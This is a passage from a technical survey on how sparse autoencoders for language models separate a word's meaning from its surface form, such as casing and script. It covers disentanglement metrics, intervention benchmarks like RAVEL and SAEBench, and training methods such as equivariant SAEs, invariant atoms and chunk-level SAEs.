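| Best single latent | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| All active latents | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Full activation | 0.78 | 0.83 |

In both SAEs, the best single latent barely predicted the behaviour, but the latents together recovered most of what the full activation could predict. In Qwen, a few latents did carry the signal. But intervening on a latent that predicted the decision with a score of 0.83 changed only about 3% of answers, so a latent that predicts a decision well may still have little effect on what the model does.

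A latent can also encode both a surface cue and reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three latents that were highly active during step-by-step reasoning and found that the model's formal mathematical output suffered as well. The paper's explanation is that the latents encode reasoning and notation together. Such a latent would fail Ma's conditions, because notation alone could activate it, but it would still be part of how the model reasons. The evidence is only suggestive, because suppression also made the text repetitive, which is a sign of more general damage.

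Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer to the doubts about reasoning latents. They trained an SAE on the average activation of a whole passage, so that no single word could dominate, and compared it with two SAEs that work token by token. They chose a latent for backtracking in each dictionary and fixed its cutoff before the test. After they rewrote the passages to remove words like "wait", the passage-level latent still detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while the token-level latents detected it in fewer than 5%. They also tested passages that kept the cue words but had no reasoning, and report that the passage-level SAE largely rejected these.

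One of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall for reasoning on the original passages, which still contained the cue words. A researcher who tested only on natural examples would have picked that SAE, even though its backtracking latent failed almost completely without the cue words.

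## Disentanglement metrics: separating what is said from how it is written

A latent for dogs that is active in every casing can still depend on casing, for example by being twice as active on "DOG" as on "dog". We can measure how well a dictionary separates concept from surface form by varying these two factors independently and measuring which latents depend on which factor. Researchers working on image models developed several scores for this. The scores need only labels for each factor, while the group-based definition of disentanglement needs a set of transformations.

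### Scoring a dictionary of dogs and cats

Take four texts, "dog", "DOG", "cat" and "CAT", all equally likely. A factored dictionary has latents for "dog", "cat" and "upper case". A split dictionary has one latent for each text. For simplicity, every latent is either on or off.

The mutual information $I(z; v)$ between a latent $z$ and a factor $v$ is the number of bits by which knowing the latent reduces our uncertainty about the factor. The animal has two equally likely values, so the uncertainty is 1 bit at the start. The factored "dog" latent removes all of it and tells us nothing about casing. The split "DOG" latent is on for a quarter of the texts, and then we know the animal. For the other three quarters, one dog and two cats remain, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The latent therefore carries

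$$I = 1 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.918 = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

about the animal and, by the same calculation, 0.311 bits about casing.

#### DCI

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). As *DCI-ES* (2022) explains, they start from a matrix $R$, where $R_{ij}$ is the importance of latent $i$ for predicting factor $j$. The importances usually come from a trained predictor, but mutual information is enough here.

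Disentanglement asks whether a latent serves only one factor. With $K$ factors, the score for latent $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}.$$

The dictionary's score is an average over latents, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance, so latents that predict nothing don't count. Completeness asks how few latents a factor needs. With $L$ latents, it is

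$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} Q_{ij} \log_L Q_{ij}, \qquad Q_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_l R_{lj}}.$$

Informativeness is one minus the error in predicting the factor from the whole code.

| Latent | Bits about the animal | Bits about casing | $D_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factored: "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Factored: "cat" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Factored: "upper case" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Split: each of the four | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 |

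The factored dictionary has a perfect disentanglement score, while the split one scores zero. The split dictionary also has zero completeness for both factors, since all four latents matter equally. The factored dictionary has a completeness of 1 for casing but only 0.37 for the animal, which two latents encode. Both dictionaries have perfect informativeness, because either code identifies the text exactly.

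If nine tenths of a latent's importance is for the animal and one tenth is for casing, its disentanglement is only 0.53, so a modest dependence on casing lowers the score by almost half. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to DCI on similar grounds, because DCI can give a low score to latents that each reflect one factor well and the rest equally poorly. Completeness has the opposite problem in large dictionaries. If $n$ of 16,384 latents share a concept equally, completeness is $1 - (\log_2 n)/14$. A concept split evenly over four latents still scores 0.86, so it is more useful to report the number of latents.

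#### The mutual information gap

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $v_k$, it takes the most informative latent, $z_{(1)}$, subtracts the information in the runner-up, $z_{(2)}$, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)}; v_k) - I(z_{(2)}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

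A score of 1 means that one latent carries all the information about the factor and no other latent carries any. Both dictionaries score 0 for the animal. In the split dictionary, all four latents carry 0.311 bits each, and in the factored dictionary, the "dog" and "cat" latents carry 1 bit each. The scores differ only for casing, where the factored dictionary scores 1 and the split dictionary scores 0.

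MIG is a poor fit for SAEs because it rewards representing each factor with a single latent. This suits an image model, where one latent can take any value and so can encode horizontal position. SAE latents are mostly zero, so a dictionary normally represents the factor "animal" with a separate latent for each animal, and MIG penalizes this.

Part of the remedy is to make each animal its own yes-or-no factor and to include more animals. With ten equally common animals, the "dog" latent carries 0.469 bits about whether the text mentions a dog, and the "cat" latent carries only 0.016, so the normalized gap is 0.97. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "DOG" still scores 0 if the two casings are equally common, because both latents carry the same amount of information. If nearly all the dogs are in lowercase, the "dog" latent carries far more information than the "DOG" latent, and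 MIG is high even though the "dog" latent never fires on "DOG".

### What unlabelled data can't settle

All of these scores need labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, in general, no training method can separate concept from form without them. Suppose independent, continuous factors generate the data. They can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, although each new factor depends on every old one. The old and new factors generate the same data, so a method that uses only the data can't identify which set is the real one.

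The four texts show the same problem with on-off factors. We can describe each text by its animal and casing, or by its animal and type, where "dog" and "CAT" are type A and "DOG" and "cat" are type B. Animal and type are independent and equally balanced, just as animal and casing are. But if we change the animal and keep the type, the casing changes too. Nothing in the list of texts makes one description better than the other.

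The theorem applies when we assume nothing about the data or the method, but SAEs assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that this assumption can be enough if the features occur in every combination and their strengths vary freely. Under those conditions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active at once.

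"DOG" can break the second condition. If the dog and capitals directions always have the same strengths, one latent can represent their sum, and the sparsity penalty favours this over using two latents. So the penalty does favour some descriptions over others, but whether it favours the one that separates meaning from casing depends on the activations.

The experimental results are also mixed. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Those models had ten latents each and no sparsity penalty, so the result may not apply to SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found more stability, with about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents having a close match in every larger dictionary, up to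 131,072 latents. But a stable direction can still mix form with meaning, so labels are still needed. Labels for casing and script are easy to produce because a program can change either one.

### Swapping one attribute

DCI and MIG measure what we can predict from a latent, but the model may not use that information. Intervention tests check whether it does by changing the latents and observing the model's output.

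Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test of this kind from entities with several attributes each. The city of Paris, for example, has a country, a continent and a language. To test a set of latents that supposedly encodes the continent, a researcher

1. runs the model on a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of",
2. runs it on a text about another city, such as "Tokyo is a large city",
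3. copies the values of the chosen latents from the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris", decodes the result and lets the model continue,
4. repeats the swap on a prompt about another attribute, such as "People in Paris speak".

The model should now answer "Asia" to the first prompt and still answer "French" to the last one. The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the new entity's value. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

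This test distinguishes the two dog-and-cat dictionaries. Suppose we want to turn "dog" into "cat" using values from "CAT". In the factored dictionary, we copy the values of the "dog" and "cat" latents and leave "upper case" alone, which gives "cat". In the split dictionary, the latent for "cat" is zero on both texts, so no choice of latents to copy can produce "cat". We can only get "dog", "CAT", a mixture of the two, or nothing.

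#### Reading the scores

A score of 0.5 is easy to get. Leaving the activation untouched gives an isolation near 1 and a cause near 0, and the average is about 0.5. In Llama 2 7B, Huang, Wu and colleagues measured these scores:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the whole activation | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| SAE | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Best supervised method | 0.601 | 0.656 |

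The SAE therefore did no better than doing nothing. For the language of a city, its latents scored 0.92 on isolation and 0.05 on cause, so swapping them had hardly any effect. For the country, they scored 0.70 on cause but only 0.40 on isolation, so the swap usually changed other attributes as well. This was an early SAE, trained on a fairly small set of Wikipedia sentences, and a linear classifier chose the latents to swap.

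The supervised method, called MDAS, uses labelled examples to search the activations for a subspace with high cause and isolation, without using a dictionary. Even MDAS had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, which suggests that the model itself entangles the attributes. A low score for an SAE is therefore hard to interpret without a supervised score for the same attributes.

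Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the collection that also supplies the absorption score, gave SAEs an easier version. They used only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and trained a mask on 7,000 labelled examples to choose which latents to swap. Their best supervised method scored 0.87. Recent SAEs for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B score around 0.7:

| SAE | Cause | Isolation | Average |
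| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents, in Chanin's audit | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 |
| From *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.717 |

Measured from 0.5, these SAEs get a little over halfway to the supervised score. That is real separation, but the rise from 0.49 doesn't measure progress in SAEs, because the model, the attributes and the way of choosing latents all changed. The mask can also select any number of latents. A good score means that some group of latents controls the attribute, but that group may be too large to find by reading labels.

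### Removing latents

Karvonen and colleagues also introduced two scores that involve removing latents. For both, they train a linear probe on the model's activations, set the latents most relevant to some property to zero, and measure how the probe's accuracy changes.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. The training texts might all be about male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns gender along with profession. The test then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures the probe's accuracy at telling professors from nurses on a balanced set of texts. The score is

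$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on the profession alone. For casing, we could train the probe only on "dog" and "CAT" and test it on all four texts. Removing the "upper case" latent from the factored dictionary leaves the animal intact. In the split dictionary, all four latents are equally relevant to casing, so removing them removes the animal too.

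Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a probe for each of several classes, such as five professions. It removes the latents for class $i$ and measures the drop $\Delta_{ij}$ in the accuracy of probe $j$. The score is the average of $\Delta_{ij}$ for $i = j$ minus its average for $i \neq j$. TPP can overlook splits by casing. Removing both the "dog" and "DOG" latents harms only the dog probe, so a dictionary that splits features by casing scores well as long as the test removes enough latents.

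Chanin's 2026 audit found that neither SCR nor TPP works reliably. On artificial data with ten latents removed, SCR ranked a dictionary made of the correct features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with the true quality of the SAEs, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. TPP had effectively no correlation with true quality (−0.03) with ten latents removed. With 500 removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either.

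RAVEL did better in the audit. Repeating the test on the same SAE changed the average score by only about 0.001, and this score was one of the seven that could distinguish similar SAEs. The cause score alone was noisier and could not distinguish them. The audit couldn't check RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL requires interventions on a real language model.

This affects one of the main findings in *SAEBench*, that Matryoshka SAEs disentangle concepts best and improve with size while most other types get worse. Much of the evidence for it came from SCR. Matryoshka SAEs also did best on RAVEL and on absorption, so the claim that they separate concepts better is still reasonable. But the evidence about size is weaker than it looked.

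### Editing towards a known answer

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested SAEs on a task whose mechanism was already fairly well understood. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and GPT-2 small should continue it with "Mary". The relevant attributes are the two names and their order.

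They first built a supervised dictionary. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts in which Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Mike, they subtracted Mary's direction and added Mike's. Edit accuracy is how often the edited activation leads to the same next token as the activation from a prompt in which Mike is the recipient. The supervised directions scored well on this measure, which shows that the model's activations separate these attributes to a useful degree.

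To test an SAE, the researchers compared the original prompt with the altered one, then removed one latent and added another to bring the two prompts' activations as close together as possible. Basic ReLU SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with it, but they had been trained on examples of this task. Basic SAEs trained on general web text, which are closer to the dictionaries people use in practice, did even worse.

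The split dictionary would pass a test of accuracy alone. To turn "DOG" into "CAT", we replace the "DOG" latent with the "CAT" latent and get exactly the right activation. RAVEL prevents this by taking values from a text that differs in both attributes, but here the new latent comes from a text that differs only in the attribute we want to change. Makelov and colleagues noticed the problem and also measured the size of each edit as the share of the reconstruction contributed by the removed latents. If the dog and capitals directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the edit removes half of the reconstruction of "DOG" with the factored dictionary and all of it with the split dictionary.

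### Tests with known concepts

Two studies from 2026 scored SAEs for real models against lists of concepts fixed in advance. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Each concept was a word in a position, such as "actor" as the subject. The paper's quality score is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so 50% is chance.

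Across six models, ordinary TopK SAEs scored between 72.5% and 97.9%, compared with 97.3% to 99.99% for SAEs that also learned from labels. The TopK SAE scored lowest on ModernBERT, even though it explained more of the variance there than the SAE trained with labels (98.0% against 96.8%), so good reconstruction did not show that the latents matched the concepts.

The score barely penalizes a latent for failing to separate a word from its position. A latent that responded to "actor" in any position would score about 99% as a detector of "actor" as the subject, because only about one in 77 of the other sentences has "actor" as its object. A test of whether latents separate a word from its position or casing should use comparison sentences that contain the same word in the other position or casing.

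Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. For each concept, they chose the best latent and threshold on one set of texts and measured F1 on another. Average F1 was highest in the two largest dictionaries for both general and specific concepts. This is surprising because earlier studies found more absorption in larger dictionaries.

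For example, in a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for the prefix "a" detected at least 88% of the texts for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still detected all of the "ah" texts but only 24 to 39% of the texts for each of the other three, which now had their own latents. The largest dictionaries again had a good latent for "a".

The dip probably came from the limit on active latents rather than from dictionary width. The smaller dictionaries could use 32 or 64 latents at a time, and the two largest could use 128. When the researchers raised the smaller ones' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. A higher limit might also reduce splits by casing, since they come from the same pressure to use few latents, but these studies didn't test that. It may have a drawback too, since rare latents in GPT-2 were less likely to stay active after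 paraphrasing when more latents could be active at once.

### Casing or script as the attribute

None of the intervention studies used casing or script as an attribute, but RAVEL's design is easy to adapt. Each word has two attributes, its meaning and its casing. One prompt asks for a French translation of the word, and another asks whether the word is in capitals. The researcher keeps only the words and prompts that the model handles correctly before any intervention, then replaces latent values with those from a word that differs in both meaning and casing. Swapping the meaning latents should change the translation but not the answer about capitals, and swapping the casing latents should do the reverse.

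Casing and meaning need different held-out data. A latent for capitals should work on any word, so the researcher can choose the casing latents on some words and test them on others. If every word has its own latent for capitals, the chosen latents will do nothing on new words, and the score will stay near 0.5. Latents for meaning are specific to certain words, so their test should use the words they were chosen on, in new prompts.

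For script, the pair could be the Serbian "pas" (dog) in Latin letters and "мачка" (cat) in Cyrillic. The surrounding prompts should be in English, because Serbian text would reveal the script regardless of the swap. For either attribute, the swap has to come after the model has assembled the word from its tokens and before attention has copied the information to later positions.

The same data can supply the DCI and MIG scores, which are worth having because each test has blind spots:

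| Failure | Scores that catch it | Scores that miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each casing of a word has its own latent | DCI disentanglement, RAVEL, edit size | DCI informativeness, edit accuracy |
| Several latents share a concept, all regardless of casing | DCI completeness, MIG | DCI disentanglement, RAVEL |
| A latent carries information that the model doesn't use | RAVEL, edit accuracy | DCI, MIG |
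| A latent misses a rare casing or script | DCI, MIG and RAVEL, if every form is equally common in the test | The same scores, on text with natural frequencies |
| The model itself ties the concept to its form | A supervised method on the same activations | Any score for the SAE alone |

Words such as "us" and "US" are useful for checking the last row. The model should tie meaning to casing for these words, so if the supervised method appears to separate meaning from casing completely, something is wrong with the prompts.

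## Training dictionaries to ignore surface form

The usual SAE loss has no term for meaning, but researchers can build pairs of equivalent texts into the training objective. Huang and colleagues' ranking loss does this in a limited way, by keeping a text's active latents above the cutoff on its paraphrase. More ambitious methods change what the SAE must reconstruct.

### Equivariant SAEs

Erdogan and Lucic train an SAE to give every rotated version of an image the same code, and fit a separate matrix to put the rotation back. This follows from their assumption that a symmetry moves the concept directions in an activation but leaves their strengths unchanged. They choose one version of each image, say the upright one, as the canonical version $x$. Let $g$ be a quarter turn, $\psi$ the model's activation, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder. After $p$ quarter turns, the SAE should still reconstruct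 the activation for the upright image, and applying the matrix $M$ to it $p$ times should give the activation for the rotated image:

$$D(E(\psi(g^p x))) = \psi(x), \qquad M^p D(E(\psi(g^p x))) = \psi(g^p x).$$

They compared three losses for the SAE:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{canonical}} &= \lVert \psi(x) - D(E(\psi(gx))) \rVert^2 \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} &= \lVert \psi(x) - D(E(\psi(x))) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E(\psi(x)) - E(\psi(gx)) \rVert^2 \\
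\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} &= \lVert \psi(x) - D(E(\psi(x))) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert D(E(\psi(x))) - D(E(\psi(gx))) \rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

With the canonical loss, the SAE receives any version of the image and is trained to reconstruct the canonical one. The other two losses train the SAE to reconstruct only canonical images and add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda = 1$, when two versions produce different latents or different reconstructions.

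In the earlier model of casing, the activation is $c$ for "dog" and $c + u$ for "DOG", and we take lowercase as canonical. An ordinary SAE lowers its penalty with a "DOG" latent that writes $(c+u)/\sqrt{2}$. Under the canonical loss, the target for "DOG" is $c$, and this latent alone has a squared error of at least 0.5. A "dog" latent that is active on both words has no error, so the combined direction no longer has an advantage.

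The canonical and output losses still allow duplicate latents. A dictionary could have two latents that both write $c$, one active only on "dog" and the other only on "DOG". Both losses are zero in this case because they depend only on the decoder's output, while the latent loss is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for the same pair. Duplicates take up space without improving anything, so training does little to favor them, but anyone who needs invariant latents should check for them.

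#### Results on artificial data and images

Erdogan and Lucic fit $M$ separately, starting from the identity and minimizing $\lVert \psi(g^p x) - M^p \psi(x) \rVert^2$. On pictures of simple shapes, the fitted $M$ explained over 97% of the variance in all three models, although the vision transformer's activations barely changed when the pictures were transformed.

Erdogan and Lucic first tested equivariant SAEs on artificial 16-dimensional activations, built from 8 to 32 known features that each came in four orientations. The baselines included ordinary SAEs of the same width and others four times as wide, which had room for a separate latent for each orientation. The equivariant SAEs were better at recovering the true directions and detecting the features, especially when there were more features than dimensions, but their reconstructions were worse. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary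 SAEs had learned directions that match no true feature but help to reconstruct many different inputs.

Choosing the canonical version at random for each orbit made the results more variable and slightly worse. With random choice, 32 features and the latent loss, the best single latent detected a feature with an average F1 of only 0.45, and the best four with 0.63.

For the shape pictures, they trained probes on reconstructions built from a limited number of latents. The table gives F1 scores with eight active latents and eight latents available to the probe, averaged over the three models:

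| Question | Rotations: best baseline | Rotations: best equivariant SAE | Rotations and flips: best baseline | Rotations and flips: best equivariant SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the shape present? | 0.779 | 0.840 | 0.805 | 0.849 |
| Is it in this position? | 0.539 | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| Is it in this orientation? | 0.747 | 0.865 | 0.521 | 0.821 |

The study reports 80 such comparisons, varying the question, the symmetry and the number of latents, and the best equivariant SAE did better in 79 of them. The large gains on orientation may be misleading. Applying $M^p$ requires knowing $p$, so if the researchers used the true value, the equivariant probes' inputs already contained information about the orientation. The first row is a cleaner comparison, and its gains are only 4 to 6 points.

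The experiments on galaxies and blood cells avoid this problem because the labels don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the latents. Equivariant SAEs did best there too, and on galaxies, probes on their latents matched a probe on the full activations. The canonical and output losses worked best on galaxies, and the latent loss worked best on blood cells. Equivariant SAEs reconstructed less accurately than ordinary SAEs on both datasets and on shapes in the vision transformer. In the two small models trained on shapes, however, they reconstructed better than baselines of the same width, so invariance doesn't always make reconstruction worse.

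Each experiment ran on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Applying the method to language models would take more compute, mainly because the model has to process every version of each text.

#### What casing and script would require

Using this method for casing requires paired activations as well as paired texts. A program can convert "running" to "RUNNING", but Llama 3 splits the uppercase word into two tokens, "RUN" and "NING", and "RUN" has no counterpart in the lowercase text. One solution is to apply the invariance term only at the last token of each word, in layers where the model has combined the word's tokens into one representation. Tokens without a counterpart would keep the ordinary loss.

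The canonical loss requires converting each text to a standard form, but the conversion doesn't have to be reversible, so even lower-casing would work. The original, normally written text is a safer standard, though, because the SAE learns to reproduce the model's activation on the standard text. If the model's activation on "the us army" encodes the wrong meaning, a lowercase standard would train the SAE to reproduce that error when the input is "the US army".

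Capitals must also change activations in a regular way for a matrix to restore them. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, $M$ has about 16.8 million entries and can fit up to 4,096 independent word pairs exactly, even if there is no regularity. So the researcher has to fit the matrix on some words and test it on others. A constant term would also help, since a matrix alone generally can't add the same vector $u$ to every activation. For script, that vector might account for much of the change, because Gurgurov and colleagues switched the script of a model's answers by adding a single direction. Misspellings are probably too irregular for a matrix, but the three SAE losses could still use them.

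Finally, the change in surface form must rarely change the meaning. Training on the pair "Polish" and "polish" would push the SAE to merge a nationality with a verb. The researcher can remove known exceptions, but names such as "Bill" and "May" make the list long, and German has its own exceptions, such as "morgen" (tomorrow) and "Morgen" (morning). Switching Serbian text between Latin and Cyrillic script changes the meaning far less often, so it would be the better first experiment.

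### Invariant atoms

Paraphrases don't form a group, and no single matrix describes their effect. Ahtesham and Zhong instead learn from examples which changes in an activation reflect meaning. They started with 1,400 sentences, called anchors, and used Mistral 7B to generate roughly 24 paraphrases and 21 variants with a different meaning for each. For "Describe the conservation of dolphins", one of the variants replaces dolphins with whales. The paraphrases cover eight styles, including formal, casual, verbose and passive, but don't include changes in casing or script.

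The method works on displacements. If $z$ is the activation at the last token of the anchor, each variant gives a difference from it:

$$\Delta z_{\text{sem}} = z_{\text{changed meaning}} - z, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{nui}} = z_{\text{reworded}} - z.$$

The method learns a matrix $A$ whose 256 columns are directions called atoms. An encoder chooses 32 atoms for each displacement and gives them positive or negative strengths $\alpha$. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is

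$$\lVert \Delta z_{\text{sem}} - A\alpha \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert A^\top \Delta z_{\text{nui}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert A^\top A - I \rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the atoms reconstruct changes in meaning, the second makes them respond weakly to rewording, and the third keeps them nearly at right angles to one another.

#### Results

To score the atoms, Ahtesham and Zhong measured the squared response $\lVert A^\top \Delta z \rVert^2$ to each change of meaning and divided it by the average response to rewordings of the same anchor. A ratio above 1 means that the atoms respond more to meaning. These are the results for five of the seven models, on variants that the training updates had not used:

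| Model | Full loss | Reconstruction term only | Random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4 9B | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.88 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek MoE 16B | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The last column shows that rewording usually moved the activation farther than changing the meaning did, probably because a rewording alters the whole sentence, while a change of meaning may alter one word. Sparse reconstruction alone barely improved on random directions. Adding the suppression term roughly doubled the ratio and made reconstruction only slightly worse; in Mistral, the average relative error rose from 0.671 to 0.701. With or without that term, the atoms leave about half of a displacement's squared length unexplained.

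The atoms respond weakly when one entity replaces another, a problem for concept detectors that the averages don't show. In Llama, the ratio was 3.80 for adding or removing a negation but only 0.56 for replacing an entity, so the atoms responded less to replacing dolphins with whales than to a typical rewording. A second version, which adjusts the strength of each atom to the anchor, raised the entity ratio in Gemma from 0.65 to 1.14 and improved the overall ratio in all seven models.

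The ratio is also easy to inflate. When the researchers let the directions vary with the anchor, it rose as high as 40.57, but the reconstruction then had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the true displacement. Absolute responses can mislead too. In Qwen2.5 7B, the learned atoms' response to formal rewordings was 7.98, compared with 2,257 for directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. Most of that reduction came from making the atoms shorter. The overall ratio only about doubled, from 0.76 to 1.63, so the response to meaning must also have shrunk more than a hundredfold.

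Interventions give better evidence that the atoms affect the model's predictions. Removing the 32 active atoms from a changed sentence's activation brought these predictions closer to those for the anchor, reducing the difference by a median of 7 to 29%, depending on the model. The reduction was almost zero for inactive atoms of the same total size.

#### Changes instead of whole activations

Invariant atoms can't replace an SAE, because their sparse code describes the difference between two texts, and someone monitoring a single passage has no anchor to subtract. Applying $A^\top$ directly to one activation gives 256 dense numbers instead of a short list of active latents. Ahtesham and Zhong used these numbers to match rewordings to their anchors. This worked better than PCA in all seven models, but better than the full activation only in Mistral and, narrowly, Qwen.

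The suppression term also penalizes $A^\top \Delta z_{\text{nui}}$ rather than changes in the sparse code, which a separate encoder computes. Nothing in the loss trains that encoder to ignore rewordings. Given a pure rewording, the encoder still selects 32 atoms. To get invariant latents, an SAE that borrowed this idea should penalize changes in the encoder's values, as the latent loss for equivariant SAEs does.

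Training takes little compute because the language model stays fixed. Collecting the activations took 20 to 30 minutes, and learning one set of atoms then took about two hours on an A100 graphics card. The whole study used about 350 hours.

### SAEs for longer passages

Matched rewordings take effort to produce, but ordinary documents already contain passages that discuss the same subject in different words. Wang and colleagues used such passages to train SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They cut two neighbouring chunks, $A$ and $B$, from a document and ran the model on each separately, so that neither could influence the other's activations. Then they averaged each chunk's activations over its $L$ tokens:

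$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t.$$

A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs $\mu_A$ from $\mu_A$. A Cross-Chunk SAE receives $\mu_A$ and has to predict the neighbour's average. If $\hat{y}(\mu)$ is the SAE's output, the two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2.$$

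A third type, Joint-Chunk, does both and uses half of the dictionary for predicting the neighbour.

All the SAEs had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active, and were trained on layer 21 activations from Qwen3.5 9B over the same billion tokens of text. The baselines were an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a temporal SAE, a method introduced in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Temporal SAE training encourages one group of latents to have similar values on adjacent tokens and leaves the rest free to represent details of individual tokens.

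#### Which surface differences averaging removes

Averaging weakens surface details that occur only once in a chunk. If "DOG" is the only capitalized word in a 128-token chunk, the capitals direction $u$ enters the average with a weight of $1/128$. But if every token is in capitals and carries $u$, the average contains it at full strength. Averaging also preserves a script or language used throughout the chunk. Training the dictionary to predict a neighbouring passage doesn't solve this, because the next passage of a Cyrillic document is usually in Cyrillic too, so a latent for the alphabet improves the prediction.

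Chunk-level training should therefore make latents less dependent on particular words, but not invariant to script. The study didn't try transliterating one chunk of each Serbian pair, which could add script invariance by making the SAE predict Latin text from Cyrillic text and vice versa.

A retrieval test supports the first half of this expectation. The task was to match each chunk to another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared at most a tenth of their distinct words. The Cross-Chunk SAE ranked the matching chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. Some of this success may come from shared language or formatting, which the test didn't control for.

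#### The census of latents

Wang and colleagues also estimated how many latents stand for something more than surface form. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and gave a language model ten passages that strongly activated each latent, all from different documents. The model wasn't told which SAE a latent came from. A latent passed if one concept explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule sufficiently explained the pattern. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, punctuation, markup and named entities.

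In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of latents passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. With 1,000 latents in each sample, the margins of error are about 3 and 2 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Joint-Chunk SAEs with three other weightings of the two tasks had pass rates of 29.5% to 34.4%.

The census doesn't measure invariance, because it uses only passages on which a latent is strongly active. A latent for dogs that never responds to "DOG" can easily pass. The rule on named entities might also fail a latent that responds to one person's name in every spelling and script. The results show that chunk-level dictionaries contain more latents with abstract meanings, but not how sensitive those latents are.

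#### A test built around the baselines' words

The Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking did far better than the token-level latents on passages without cue words, but the researchers built the passages in a way that favours this result. They removed the words that had activated the two token-level SAEs, and kept them in the passages meant to trigger false alarms. They did not do the same for words or phrases on which the Mean-Chunk latent might depend. Wang and colleagues reply that people searching for reasoning need to find the examples that lack obvious cues. That is a good reason to run the test, but the test does not show how the Mean-Chunk latent would do against cues chosen to fool it.

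Their combined score is the mean of the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected, averaged over backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning. A latent that is never active scores 50%. BatchTopK (46.6%) and the temporal SAE (25.9%) scored below that baseline. The three extra Joint-Chunk SAEs scored 59.2 to 64.0%, a moderate improvement.

The main drawback is lost detail. A chunk-level latent can show that a passage involves backtracking, but not which words express it or whether the model treats "dog" and "DOG" alike. Its decoder direction can still act on single tokens. When the researchers added such directions at every token as the model generated text, the Mean-Chunk SAE had the highest steering score.

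### Risks of imposing invariance

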